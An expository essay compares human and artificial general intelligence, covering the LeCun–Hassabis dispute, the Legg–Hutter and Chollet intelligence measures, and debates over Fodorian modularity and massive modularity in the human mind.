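# Human and artificial general intelligence compared: general capacity, specialised abilities and the intelligence of groups

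## Three meanings of "general" intelligence

General intelligence is the capacity to solve many different kinds of problem, including kinds that neither evolution nor training prepared the solver for. Psychologists have long argued over whether it is one ability in people or several. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. People are the usual standard because they can prove theorems, play the piano and run airlines with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Why they can do this is an open question, and some researchers doubt that "general" is the right word for it.

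### LeCun against Hassabis

That doubt became a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and that their sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes both arguments.

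LeCun had been making the point for some time. In a Paris talk of February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he gave human specialisation as Meta's reason for preferring the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence". At Columbia University, as Columbia Engineering reported, he observed that all the problems people can imagine are problems people can imagine. This tautology describes a selection effect, because people judging the range of human thought can consider only the problems they can imagine, and so may conclude that it has no limits. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues have since argued the case at length in a paper. On the podcast his example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because brains lack the memory to search many branching lines of play.

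Hassabis conceded that a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it actually meets, because by the no-free-lunch theorem any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For him, generality concerns what a system could learn. He wrote that brains and large AI models approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and that in theory such an architecture can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". As for chess, he thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game.

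The Turing-machine argument is too weak to support Hassabis's conclusion. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, since it will run any program that someone writes for it. A learner, however, has to find the program, and "enough time and memory (and data)" leaves open the main question of how much of each it needs. LeCun's chess example shows that people fall short of the best possible play, but those who call people general don't claim that they play perfectly.

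LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about current machines than about the word "general". A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Engineers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers so that the actual next piece becomes more probable, and then train it further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. LeCun thinks scaling up such models will not produce human-level AI. Hassabis, whose company builds them, said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. In a later report by The Decoder, his colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini program, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they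 still cannot learn from experience.

### Doing, learning and consistency

Vinyals's answer makes sense only if "general" has more than one meaning. *Breadth* is how many different tasks a system can do now. *Learning* is how many it could learn to do, and how easily. *Consistency* is how steady its scores are from one test to another.

Breadth of ability and the capacity to learn do not always go together. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child can do far less but adapts to new situations quickly, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means breadth or learning. Legg and Hutter also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers rebuilt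 it. They add that time matters. Solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, and solving it eventually may only take a blind search through every possible answer. They place intelligence between the two, in adapting as fast as the problem allows.

Consistency can be measured across a population or within a single system. Across a population, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a general factor, *g*. Within a single system, consistency depends on which tasks the system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two AI models can have the same average score when one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They order tasks by difficulty and measure how tightly a model's successes cluster. A model counts as general if it succeeds on the easy tasks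 and its success rate then drops sharply, and as specialised if its successes are scattered along the scale.

This formula is a poor measure of breadth. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1, and nothing beyond, scores about 3.5, while a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.2. The second model can do everything the first can and more, yet it is rated as less general. The same paper also defines generality as expected performance over a whole range of tasks, which is breadth, so it uses the word in two ways within a few pages.

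### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter condensed some seventy published definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and the total in any environment cannot exceed 1. A game, an exam or a puzzle fits this frame. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

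$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and that respect the limit on reward. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Since the set is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves the weight with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

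Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but intelligence tests mark 10 as correct.

The measure captures breadth because it adds up an agent's rewards across environments, regardless of how the agent acquired its skills. Deep Blue scores close to zero because it excels in only one environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought rewards after each observation. The measure reflects learning indirectly, since no agent could store ready answers for infinitely many environments.

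People may not score well on this measure either. Much of the human brain exists to process signals from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score higher than people. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had therefore conceded much of LeCun's point eighteen years before the quarrel. The same observation is also the best support for Hassabis's distinction, because people could do badly on a universal scale and still learn an impressive range of things in the world they live in.

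The measure is hard to use because no program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is fundamental because the weights based on Occam's razor determine how agents rank. Running a hospital takes a very long description, so skill at it would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

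### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone. Developers can make a system skilled at a known task by building in knowledge or giving it huge amounts of practice, and it may still fail at other tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players in a restricted version with 16 of the game's 100-odd characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

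Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. Stripped to its core, the formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system already contains before it starts to practise. *Experience* is the new, relevant information it takes in during practice. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far a good solution at test time departs from what the system had at the start and from the simplest program that fits the practice examples. If those examples give the whole answer, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does. If two systems reach the same skill on a task that is equally difficult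 for both, and priors and experience add up to 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first gets twice the score. The full version also weights each task by how much people value skill at it, and each course of practice by its probability.

This is the learning sense of "general", and Chollet ties it to a chosen range of tasks. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and proposes human tasks as the reference, because people are themselves specialised. For example, people can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a handful of points on a map by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Yet Chollet shares Hassabis's wonder at how much people can do. He thinks minds are like human bodies, which evolved for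 the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but would not survive on Venus. On this account, people are both specialised and general, and the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is largely about how wide a range of tasks to compare them with.

Chollet's formula uses the same kind of program-length complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute it exactly either. For practical use, he offered a benchmark, a fixed set of abstract grid puzzles for scoring AI models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle. The warning applies more to the benchmark than to the formula, because the formula leaves the choice of tasks open.

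### Modules and the Müller-Lyer illusion

Chollet's measure takes account of how much a system already contains, and Legg and Hutter's looks only at behaviour, but neither requires a particular design, whether one general mechanism or many special ones. Arguments about people are usually about that design, and they turn on a few terms from psychology. A mental process is *domain-general* if it works on many kinds of problem and *domain-specific* if it works on one restricted kind, such as recognising faces. A *module* is a mental mechanism specialised for one job. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word a stricter sense in 1983, with nine marks that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains:

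| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The mechanism handles a narrow class of inputs, such as faces or sentences. |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input appears: English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. |
| Limited central accessibility | People are aware of its output but not of the steps that led there. |
| Fast processing | It finishes within about half a second. |
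| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use what the rest of the mind knows while it works. |
| Shallow outputs | It delivers cheap, basic classifications, "dog" but not "proton". |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own dedicated brain circuitry. |
| Characteristic breakdown | Brain damage can disable it and spare the rest, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces. |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a common schedule: single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24. |

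A mechanism needs most of these marks, to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters most. The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines have the same length, but the one with fins splayed outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with fins folded back. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal, so the knowledge has apparently not reached the part of the mind that judges length.

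Western adults are more susceptible to the illusion than adults elsewhere, and some Kalahari hunter-gatherers are nearly immune. The mechanism therefore seems to depend partly on upbringing rather than being wholly fixed at birth. However, these differences do not show that an adult can switch the illusion off by thinking, so the mechanism could still be encapsulated at the moment of seeing.

Fodor held that only perception and language are modular, not reasoning or belief formation. Later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers defend *massive modularity*, the claim that the whole mind, including reasoning, consists largely of modules. To make this claim plausible, they loosen Fodor's definition of a module, so evidence that reasoning is not encapsulated may count against modular reasoning in his sense but not in theirs.

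### Three explanations of human range

People do many things that evolution never prepared them for, and there are three main explanations. One is that each person has a domain-general capacity to learn and reason, and applies it to law, chess and cooking. Another is that the mind is a collection of specialised abilities, which people combine and put to new uses. The third is that a single mind is fairly limited alone, and people owe most of their generality to groups and culture, through what others worked out and taught them.

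These explanations can be combined. Chollet thinks the mind is neither a pure blank slate nor a pure collection of special-purpose programs, and he grants that pooling many people increases generality, though only incrementally. The explanations differ on questions that can be investigated. They differ on whether practice at one task helps with a quite different one, and on whether scores on different tests rise together because of one shared cause or because the tests draw on overlapping abilities. They also differ on how much a clever adult could do without anything learned from other people, and on whether an AI developer who wanted human range would need a better learner, a larger stock of specialised skills, or many agents that build on one another's work.

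## The view that people have one general capacity to learn and reason

On this view, a lawyer, a cook and a physicist use the same general capacity to learn and reason, and differ mainly in what they have learned with it. Most people who hold this view accept that humans also have specialised mechanisms for seeing and hearing. They argue for a capacity that can be applied to any subject based on what people can do, how people form beliefs, the anatomy of the brain and the theory of computation. These arguments vary considerably in strength and do not all support the same conclusion.

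### Skills too new for evolution

Natural selection can shape a mechanism for a task only if the task recurs for many generations and people who do it well leave more offspring. Physics, chess and programming are too recent for that. In his reply to LeCun, Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He pointed to science and the Boeing 747 as the work of brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, The Decoder reported.

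*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay from 2014, suggests that general intelligence may be much harder to achieve than people assume. One reader replied with the argument from novelty, that people became programmers and chemical engineers long before natural selection could have given them a special intelligence for either job. This argument stands, because people write programs without inheriting an instinct for programming. The reader also said that a general capacity would explain why specialist species do not already occupy these niches, but this point is weak because the niches did not exist for any species to evolve in.

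People could learn a new skill by combining several specialised abilities rather than using a single general mechanism. A chess player, for example, could rely on recognising shapes, remembering places and guessing what another person intends, all of which have uses older than chess. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives the example of the idea of a tool, which combines the idea of a physical object with the idea of somebody's goal. He also notes that children learn to speak instinctively but learn to read only with instruction and effort. This difference would be odd if a single mechanism learned all subjects in the same way.

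Defenders can reply that a general capacity need not find everything equally easy, and that people may have inborn help with speech that they lack with reading. They can also say that even a mind made of specialised parts needs something to select and combine those parts for tasks that none of them evolved for, and that this is the general capacity. The dispute is then about how much this selecting and combining involves. A simple switch that sent each problem to the right specialised part would hardly count as a general capacity, but it also could not have handled the first chemistry problem anyone met, because no part was specialised for chemistry.

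The 2014 essay also questions whether generality is worth the effort. Suppose that a mind has social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored up to 100, and that its power is the three scores multiplied together. If minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful. The essay's numbers are invented to show a possibility, and slightly different ones reverse the result. If the same effort produced a mind scoring 14 on every scale, the generalist would win with 2,744. The answer depends on whether improving one ability also improves the others with little extra effort, and the existence of programmers does not settle that.

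The novelty argument also does not establish how much of the achievement belongs to each programmer. The essay acknowledges that human intelligence has been very successful, but argues that "a minimum of understanding and planning" goes a long way when each generation builds on the last. A modern programmer starts with languages, textbooks and machines that other people made. The argument is therefore good evidence that people can learn unfamiliar things, but much weaker evidence about what makes that learning possible.

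### Fodor's argument about belief

Fodor, whose nine marks define a module in the strict sense, offered a more precise argument about what information a thinker can use. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he contrasts a blink with a chess move. A person blinks when a friend jabs a finger close to her eye, even if she is certain he would never hurt her, because the reflex cannot use what she knows about his character. Her chess moves depend on whether she wants to win, lose or fool around, on what she believes about her opponent, and on what she thinks he believes about her.

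Fodor thought that forming beliefs in general resembles the chess move, because it has two properties that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows could matter to any question. In Fodor's words, "our botany constrains our astronomy", provided someone can find the connection. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as how simple that body is and how much of it a new belief would overturn.

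Human reasoning is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows could bear on whether a claim is true. For example, a neighbour testifies in a burglary trial that she saw the defendant climb out of a back window at eleven at night and recognised his face by moonlight. She is calm and consistent and has no reason to lie. But one juror owns a telescope, and remembers driving out to the country that night because there was no moon. A fact the juror learned through a hobby has damaged the prosecution's case. In another trial, the relevant fact might be about bus timetables or cataracts.

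The prosecution also has evidence that the defendant's phone was near the house and that a stolen watch was in his car. The defence replies that the neighbour was mistaken, that the defendant had lent his phone to a cousin and that a passenger left the watch in the car. The juror may find each explanation believable but still doubt that all three are true. If each had a one in five chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be 1 in 125, whereas a single burglary would explain all the evidence. This simplicity is Quinean because it is a property of the whole story rather than of any one piece of evidence.

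Suppose a juror judged testimony using a specialised mechanism that could draw only on its own store of facts about nervous witnesses and the distance at which people recognise faces. The juror would accept the neighbour as honest and sharp-eyed without considering that there was no moon. Adding the phases of the moon to the store would correct this verdict, but not one that depended on a bus timetable. A store good enough for every trial would have to contain everything the juror knows, so the mechanism would no longer be encapsulated. Since encapsulation is essential to a module in Fodor's sense, he concluded that whatever forms beliefs is not a module.

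### Objections to Fodor

Fodor drew heavily on the history of science, and his critics think this led him to overestimate the mental powers he had to explain. Pinker points out that a scientific conclusion takes thousands of people, working over centuries with instruments, journals and mutual criticism, while one brain makes a common-sense inference in seconds. Carruthers says much the same in *On Fodor's Problem*. Pinker quotes Fodor's answer that it seemed "wildly implausible" that human cognition had changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker rightly calls this a non sequitur, because he was comparing one mind with an institution, not past minds with present ones.

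However, the juror is one person working without instruments, and she may think of the moon before the witness has finished speaking, so isotropy survives the objection. The Quinean property is harder to defend, because real jurors do not review everything they believe. Pinker thinks people mostly rely on a few handy cues, as investors did in the dot-com bubble when they copied everyone else. Fodor had already argued that choosing a cue is as hard as the original problem. Whether to take Jones's advice on potato futures, for example, depends on what one believes about Jones, markets and so on. Pinker replies that this would matter only if people chose reliably, and often they don't. But Fodor's argument does not need perfect jurors, because it requires only that people draw fairly widely on what they know when they form beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that is hard to deny.

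Carruthers accepts that people combine ideas from different subjects, and tries to explain it without giving up modules. On his account, specialised mechanisms pass their results to the language faculty, which can join sentences about the same thing. For example, it can combine "the toy is in a corner beside a long wall" with "the toy is beside a blue wall" to form a sentence about a long blue wall. The person then hears the new sentence as inner speech, and all the mechanisms receive it as fresh input. This could explain how the juror puts "she saw him by moonlight" together with "there was no moon". It does not explain the harder part, which is why she thought of the moon at all, out of everything she knows. Carruthers offers the proposal as a sketch and adds components for creativity and for choosing the best explanation.

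He also argues directly for encapsulation, on the grounds that a mechanism that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would never finish. The arithmetic supports him if the mechanism has to compare every combination of beliefs, since just a hundred beliefs form about 10³⁰ combinations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a mechanism can have access to every belief without searching through them all. Pinker's example is an internet search engine, which finds the most relevant page on the whole Web by consulting an index it built in advance.

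Pinker describes another design that better matches how the juror reasons, a *constraint-satisfaction network*. Each point in the network stands for a possible fact and has a number for how likely that fact is. Linked points raise each other's numbers if their facts are consistent and lower them if their facts conflict. When the number for "there was no moon" goes up, the number for "she recognised his face" goes down, which lowers the number for "he was the burglar". The changes spread until the numbers settle. Each point directly affects only the points linked to it, but the final numbers reflect how well all the facts fit together.

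Pinker put this forward against Fodor, who had said that nobody had any idea what kind of design could do such a thing. It also supports Fodor's side, though, because a network in which facts about the moon can affect conclusions about a burglary is not encapsulated. Pinker would divide the network into domains such as physical objects, living things and minds, so that people don't waste time reasoning about rocks as if they had minds. These divisions could be more or less strict, but the example of the juror shows that they cannot be very strict.

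Still, Fodor's conclusion is narrower than the view it supports. It rules out sealed-off mechanisms for forming beliefs, but several different reasoning mechanisms could share one store of knowledge. It also has little bearing on learning. Fodor also did not think it would help anyone build a mind, since he held that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

### One learning procedure across the cortex

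The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued in 1978 that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, repeats one basic circuit across its whole surface. On his account, the circuit does the same job in visual and auditory areas, which differ because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has since put the idea in computational terms. He argues that the cortex starts with almost no knowledge and runs roughly the same learning procedure everywhere, with local adjustments, and that inborn drives in older structures such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem steer what it learns.

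If this is right, the argument from novelty becomes much stronger. A procedure that can learn to see, hear and follow a sentence already handles very different kinds of input, and physics would be one more thing for it to learn. The idea also conflicts less with Fodor's view than it first appears to. He thought that perception was modular and largely innate, but a uniform learner could build specialised, encapsulated mechanisms, such as adult vision, through experience.

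*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory online essay, treats specialised perception as evidence against the view that people use a general procedure. Damage to one brain region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to tell other objects apart, so the machinery for objects evidently cannot take over. Babies of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human ones. The essay argues that a fully general system for faces would not narrow in this way. However, a general learner that adapts to the faces around it would also be expected to narrow. The evidence shows that the finished skill is narrow, but not how it arose. The essay also acknowledges that in people born blind the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille.

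A more serious difficulty is that similar tissue can compute different things, just as identical memory chips can hold a spreadsheet or a game. Uniform anatomy therefore makes a shared procedure plausible but doesn't establish it. Mice also have a neocortex, so even if one procedure runs throughout it, defenders still have to explain why people, unlike mice, can use it for physics. Possible explanations include size, language and culture.

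### What a universal learner would lack

Hassabis's Turing-machine argument left open how much time and data a learner needs. A learner with no built-in preferences would need to see every case. Suppose someone wants to learn which mushrooms are edible and describes each kind by ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible kinds, and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for sorting them into edible and poisonous. After the learner has seen 1,000 kinds, 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, still fit. Half of those rules classify any given one of the remaining 24 kinds as edible and half classify it as poisonous, so a learner that treated every rule as equally likely to be correct could not tell which it was.

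Fast learning depends on favouring some rules from the start. Pinker, who calls equivalence to a Turing machine a red herring, makes this point about language. Turing machines can generate vastly more languages than people could ever speak, and children could not learn any language if they had to consider all of these.

A better version of the argument starts with Alan Turing, who modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. A person with enough paper and patience can follow any explicit procedure that someone writes out for them. This ability is very general, but it relies on paper for memory and often on another person to find the procedure.

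Hassabis had already granted that finite systems specialise to some degree, and a defender of one general capacity can add that the world is far more orderly than a random list of mushrooms. The same few preferences, such as those for simple causes and persistent patterns, may help people learn about chemistry, cooking and gossip. Supporters of a compact general intelligence and those who expect an ensemble disagree about whether one set of preferences is enough for nearly everything people learn, which is an empirical question.

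### Compact or ensemble

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls general intelligence *compact* if one method, not assembled from narrower ones, works efficiently across most real-world problems. It calls general intelligence an *ensemble* if only narrow methods are efficient and a general mind is a system for selecting, creating and combining them. If intelligence is compact, someone who gets better at predicting the weather should also get somewhat better at predicting elections, rather than having to learn elections separately, as they would if it were an ensemble. The essay leans towards an ensemble in people, though with little confidence, and treats the two possibilities as ends of a spectrum.

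The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Hutter defined AIXI, the ideal agent under Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, in a single equation. The essay still does not count AIXI as compact, presumably because it weighs every program that might describe its surroundings. In *Will future deep learning models…*, Pinker complains that no logician has set out what general intelligence would ideally consist of. AIXI is such an ideal, but no computer can run it, so the complaint holds for anything that somebody could build.

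AI gives some evidence that a simple method can replace several special ones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves in the board game Go and another to judge positions. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network that learned by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this supported his view over that of the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend more on accumulated knowledge and special-purpose components. The evidence is limited because, although the training method could be applied to other board games, the network it produced could play only Go.

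Another reader of the 2014 essay proposed that human generality works this way too. People may have something like a "skill acquisition module", which is not generally intelligent itself but builds specialised mechanisms for whatever a person practises. Its range depends on which subjects can be translated into forms the mind already handles well. A graph, for example, turns prices into heights and slopes, which people can judge by eye. This would explain why a chess master's skill can be narrow although almost anyone can learn chess, and why reading takes effort while speech does not. The "Compact" essay would class this arrangement as an ensemble, because its definition allows for narrow methods made on the spot. A defender of general capacity could just as fairly call it a general capacity, since the same module works on every subject.

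The 2014 essay suggests that such a builder might need a general understanding of the problem before it could construct the right skill. Fodor's potato futures example raises the same difficulty, since choosing a method can take as much knowledge as solving the problem. Practice can overcome this difficulty when results are quick and clear. AlphaGo Zero needed no understanding of Go in advance, because every game ended in a win or a loss that it could learn from, and a student programmer likewise sees at once when a program crashes. The juror can't learn this way, because she may never have judged a burglary before, she has only one chance, and nobody will tell her whether the verdict was right.

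## The view that the mind is a collection of specialised abilities

The juror in the burglary trial cannot practise judging such cases. On the view that the mind is a collection of specialised abilities, she relies largely on mental mechanisms she inherited, much as she inherited a heart and a liver. These mechanisms evolved because, over thousands of generations, people who could recognise a lie, a threat or a broken promise left more descendants than people who could not. She uses them in court, although they did not evolve for that purpose.

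Almost everyone accepts that people have some specialised mental mechanisms. Massive modularity is the controversial version of the view because it says that reasoning also depends on such mechanisms, which leaves little or no role for a general capacity.

### Cosmides and Tooby's four arguments

The best-known case for massive modularity comes from evolutionary psychology. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) give four reasons why natural selection could not have produced a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms.

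Cosmides and Tooby first argue from engineering that a mechanism that does two different jobs has to compromise between them, while two specialised mechanisms do not. Vervet monkeys, for example, have to climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass if there is a snake. They have a separate alarm call for each predator, because listeners could not tell from a single call which of these to do. Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to be divided into specialised mechanisms, as the body is divided into organs.

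The immune system, one of the organs they mention, weakens the comparison. It has a single function, but it makes antibodies against germs that the person's ancestors never encountered. A mechanism with a specialised purpose can therefore still handle a wide range of cases, and reasoning could be like this. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) proposes another alternative, the "Library Model", in which general-purpose mechanisms draw on a store of specialised knowledge. For example, a doctor could use the same reasoning mechanism for every disease and look up the facts about each one in a library.

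Fodor argued that even if the mind is a product of natural selection, it does not follow that it consists of modules. *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism* (2022) accepts this argument but rejects his doubts about whether the mind evolved by natural selection at all. Cosmides and Tooby reply that selection could not have favoured a general problem-solver for its future usefulness in physics, only for its performance on problems that people's ancestors met. That is true, but those ancestors may often have met unfamiliar problems. If prey, weather and neighbours changed within a lifetime, people who coped well with change would have left more children.

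The second argument is that a creature that learns by trial and error needs some way to tell success from failure, and no single test of success works for every part of life. For example, it is a mistake to choose a close relative as a sexual partner, but it is also a mistake to neglect one when deciding whom to help. A learner that discovered the danger of sex with relatives and generalised it to avoiding relatives altogether would do badly. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people need a separate mechanism for each domain in which success means something different.

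However, this argument is about goals more than reasoning. A defender of Fodor can reply that truth is the standard of success for beliefs in every domain. One reasoning mechanism could work out who is a relative and who is hungry, while different inborn desires determined what the person did about it. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, inborn drives steer a uniform learning procedure in this way. Cosmides and Tooby say that psychologists have paid too much attention to knowledge and too little to action, and their argument does show that a mind needs several built-in goals.

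Their third argument, from the *poverty of the stimulus*, is that people know things they could not have learned from experience. The example they develop furthest is the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for when helping a relative spreads the helper's genes:

$$C < rB$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the helper and $B$ the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and $r$ is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 3 and benefit him 4. Since 3 is more than half of 4, she should refuse. But her mother is equally related to both children, so the mother's genes do better if the daughter helps whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Her brother's genes do better if she helps whenever the benefit exceeds half the cost. Both would therefore urge her to help. She can't observe the effect on later generations, and the people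 around her have reasons to teach her the wrong rule, whereas natural selection has in effect tested such rules on millions of people.

Fodor firmly believed in innate knowledge, but he objected that such arguments support innateness, not modules. A general reasoner could be born with the relevant information and use it like any other information. Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, assumes that innate information about a subject belongs inside a separate learning mechanism for that subject. This is one possible arrangement, and it has an advantage, because a general reasoner would also have to recognise when each piece of innate information applied.

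This leads to the fourth argument, *combinatorial explosion*. If a creature has 10 possible actions at each step, it has a million possible plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a truly general system has no inborn knowledge of what matters, so it would have to consider every plan and could not decide in time to escape the leopard. Fodor agreed that this was a serious problem for any known kind of computation, but took it as a sign that nobody understands how people form beliefs.

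Cosmides and Tooby define a domain-general mind as one with no built-in preferences, and their argument works against a mind of that kind. Few defenders of a general capacity believe in such a mind, since they can accept a few broad preferences. Cosmides and Tooby also allow that some domain-general mechanisms may exist if specialised ones surround them. Their arguments make it very unlikely that people are born with no built-in preferences, but do not establish how much of adult reasoning is specialised.

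### Carruthers's three arguments

Carruthers starts from an everyday meaning of "module". Someone with a modular hi-fi can replace the tape deck without touching the CD player, and a mind is modular in this sense if it has separable parts with separate functions. The parts may overlap, and most of them are for learning. A desert ant, for example, has a system for working out the distance and direction of food from its nest. The ant can use this information to carry food straight home or to return for more. Modules of this kind allow flexible behaviour, although critics often assume that they make it rigid.

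His argument from biology is that evolution builds complex systems a piece at a time. It can improve one piece without ruining the rest only if the pieces are fairly independent, so a complex mind should consist of modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many biological traits cannot change independently. The developmental processes that give people two lungs also make the rest of the body symmetrical, and there is evidence that one area of the brain cannot grow much without others growing too. Evolution may therefore have had to change several mental abilities together.

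A related argument is that if animal minds are massively modular, and the human mind evolved from them through a series of small additions, the human mind should be massively modular too. However, evidence that animals have specialised ways of learning does not show that their whole minds are modular. Even if they are, many small additions could together have changed the overall design.

Carruthers relies mainly on an argument about computation, which reverses Fodor's pessimistic one. He argues that the brain does compute its conclusions, so reasoning must be encapsulated. Pinker's example of the search engine undermines this argument. The conclusion also goes too far, because even if every mental process ignored some information, those processes might not be modules in any other respect.

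One reason Carruthers gave for setting neural networks aside was that they had so far succeeded mainly at recognising patterns. That judgement is now out of date, because a remark about the moon can change a large language model's answer to a question about a burglary. Neither Carruthers nor Fodor can still rely on the claim that nobody knows how a computer could use information about one subject to answer a question about another. This does not show that brains work the same way as these networks, or that the networks have no specialised parts.

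Some defenders think that all these objections misunderstand what they mean by "module". *Modularity in cognition* replies to critics that evolutionary psychologists use the word for a mechanism with a specialised function. In this sense, massive modularity is a weak claim. Even a mechanism whose function was to reason about anything at all would count as a module, so a defender of a general capacity could accept the claim. The two sides disagree only if modules are also supposed to be domain-specific, and most defenders of modules do say that they are.

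### How modules could produce flexible thought

A mind made only of specialised mechanisms seems to need something to send each piece of information to the right one, and Fodor argued that whatever does this must be domain-general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the evolutionary psychologist H. Clark Barrett answers that no such sorter is needed. Perceptual systems could put their results in a shared workspace, and each specialised mechanism could react only to results of the right shape, as an enzyme reacts only with molecules that fit it.

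This solves the sorting problem, but people also combine ideas from different domains. Carruthers's proposal that language joins them has some experimental support. Researchers showed rats food in one corner of a rectangular enclosure, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They ignored strong scents and wall patterns that would have distinguished the two corners. Children under about six make the same mistake in a room with one coloured wall. Adults normally do not, unless they have to repeat a stream of speech aloud while they search, which keeps their language faculty busy. Copying a complicated rhythm does not have this effect.

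The experiment suggests that adults use language to combine "left of the long wall" with "near the blue wall". But it tested disoriented people looking for a hidden object, so the result may not extend to other kinds of thought. Carruthers himself mentions a man with severe loss of grammar who could still find the fault in a complex machine.

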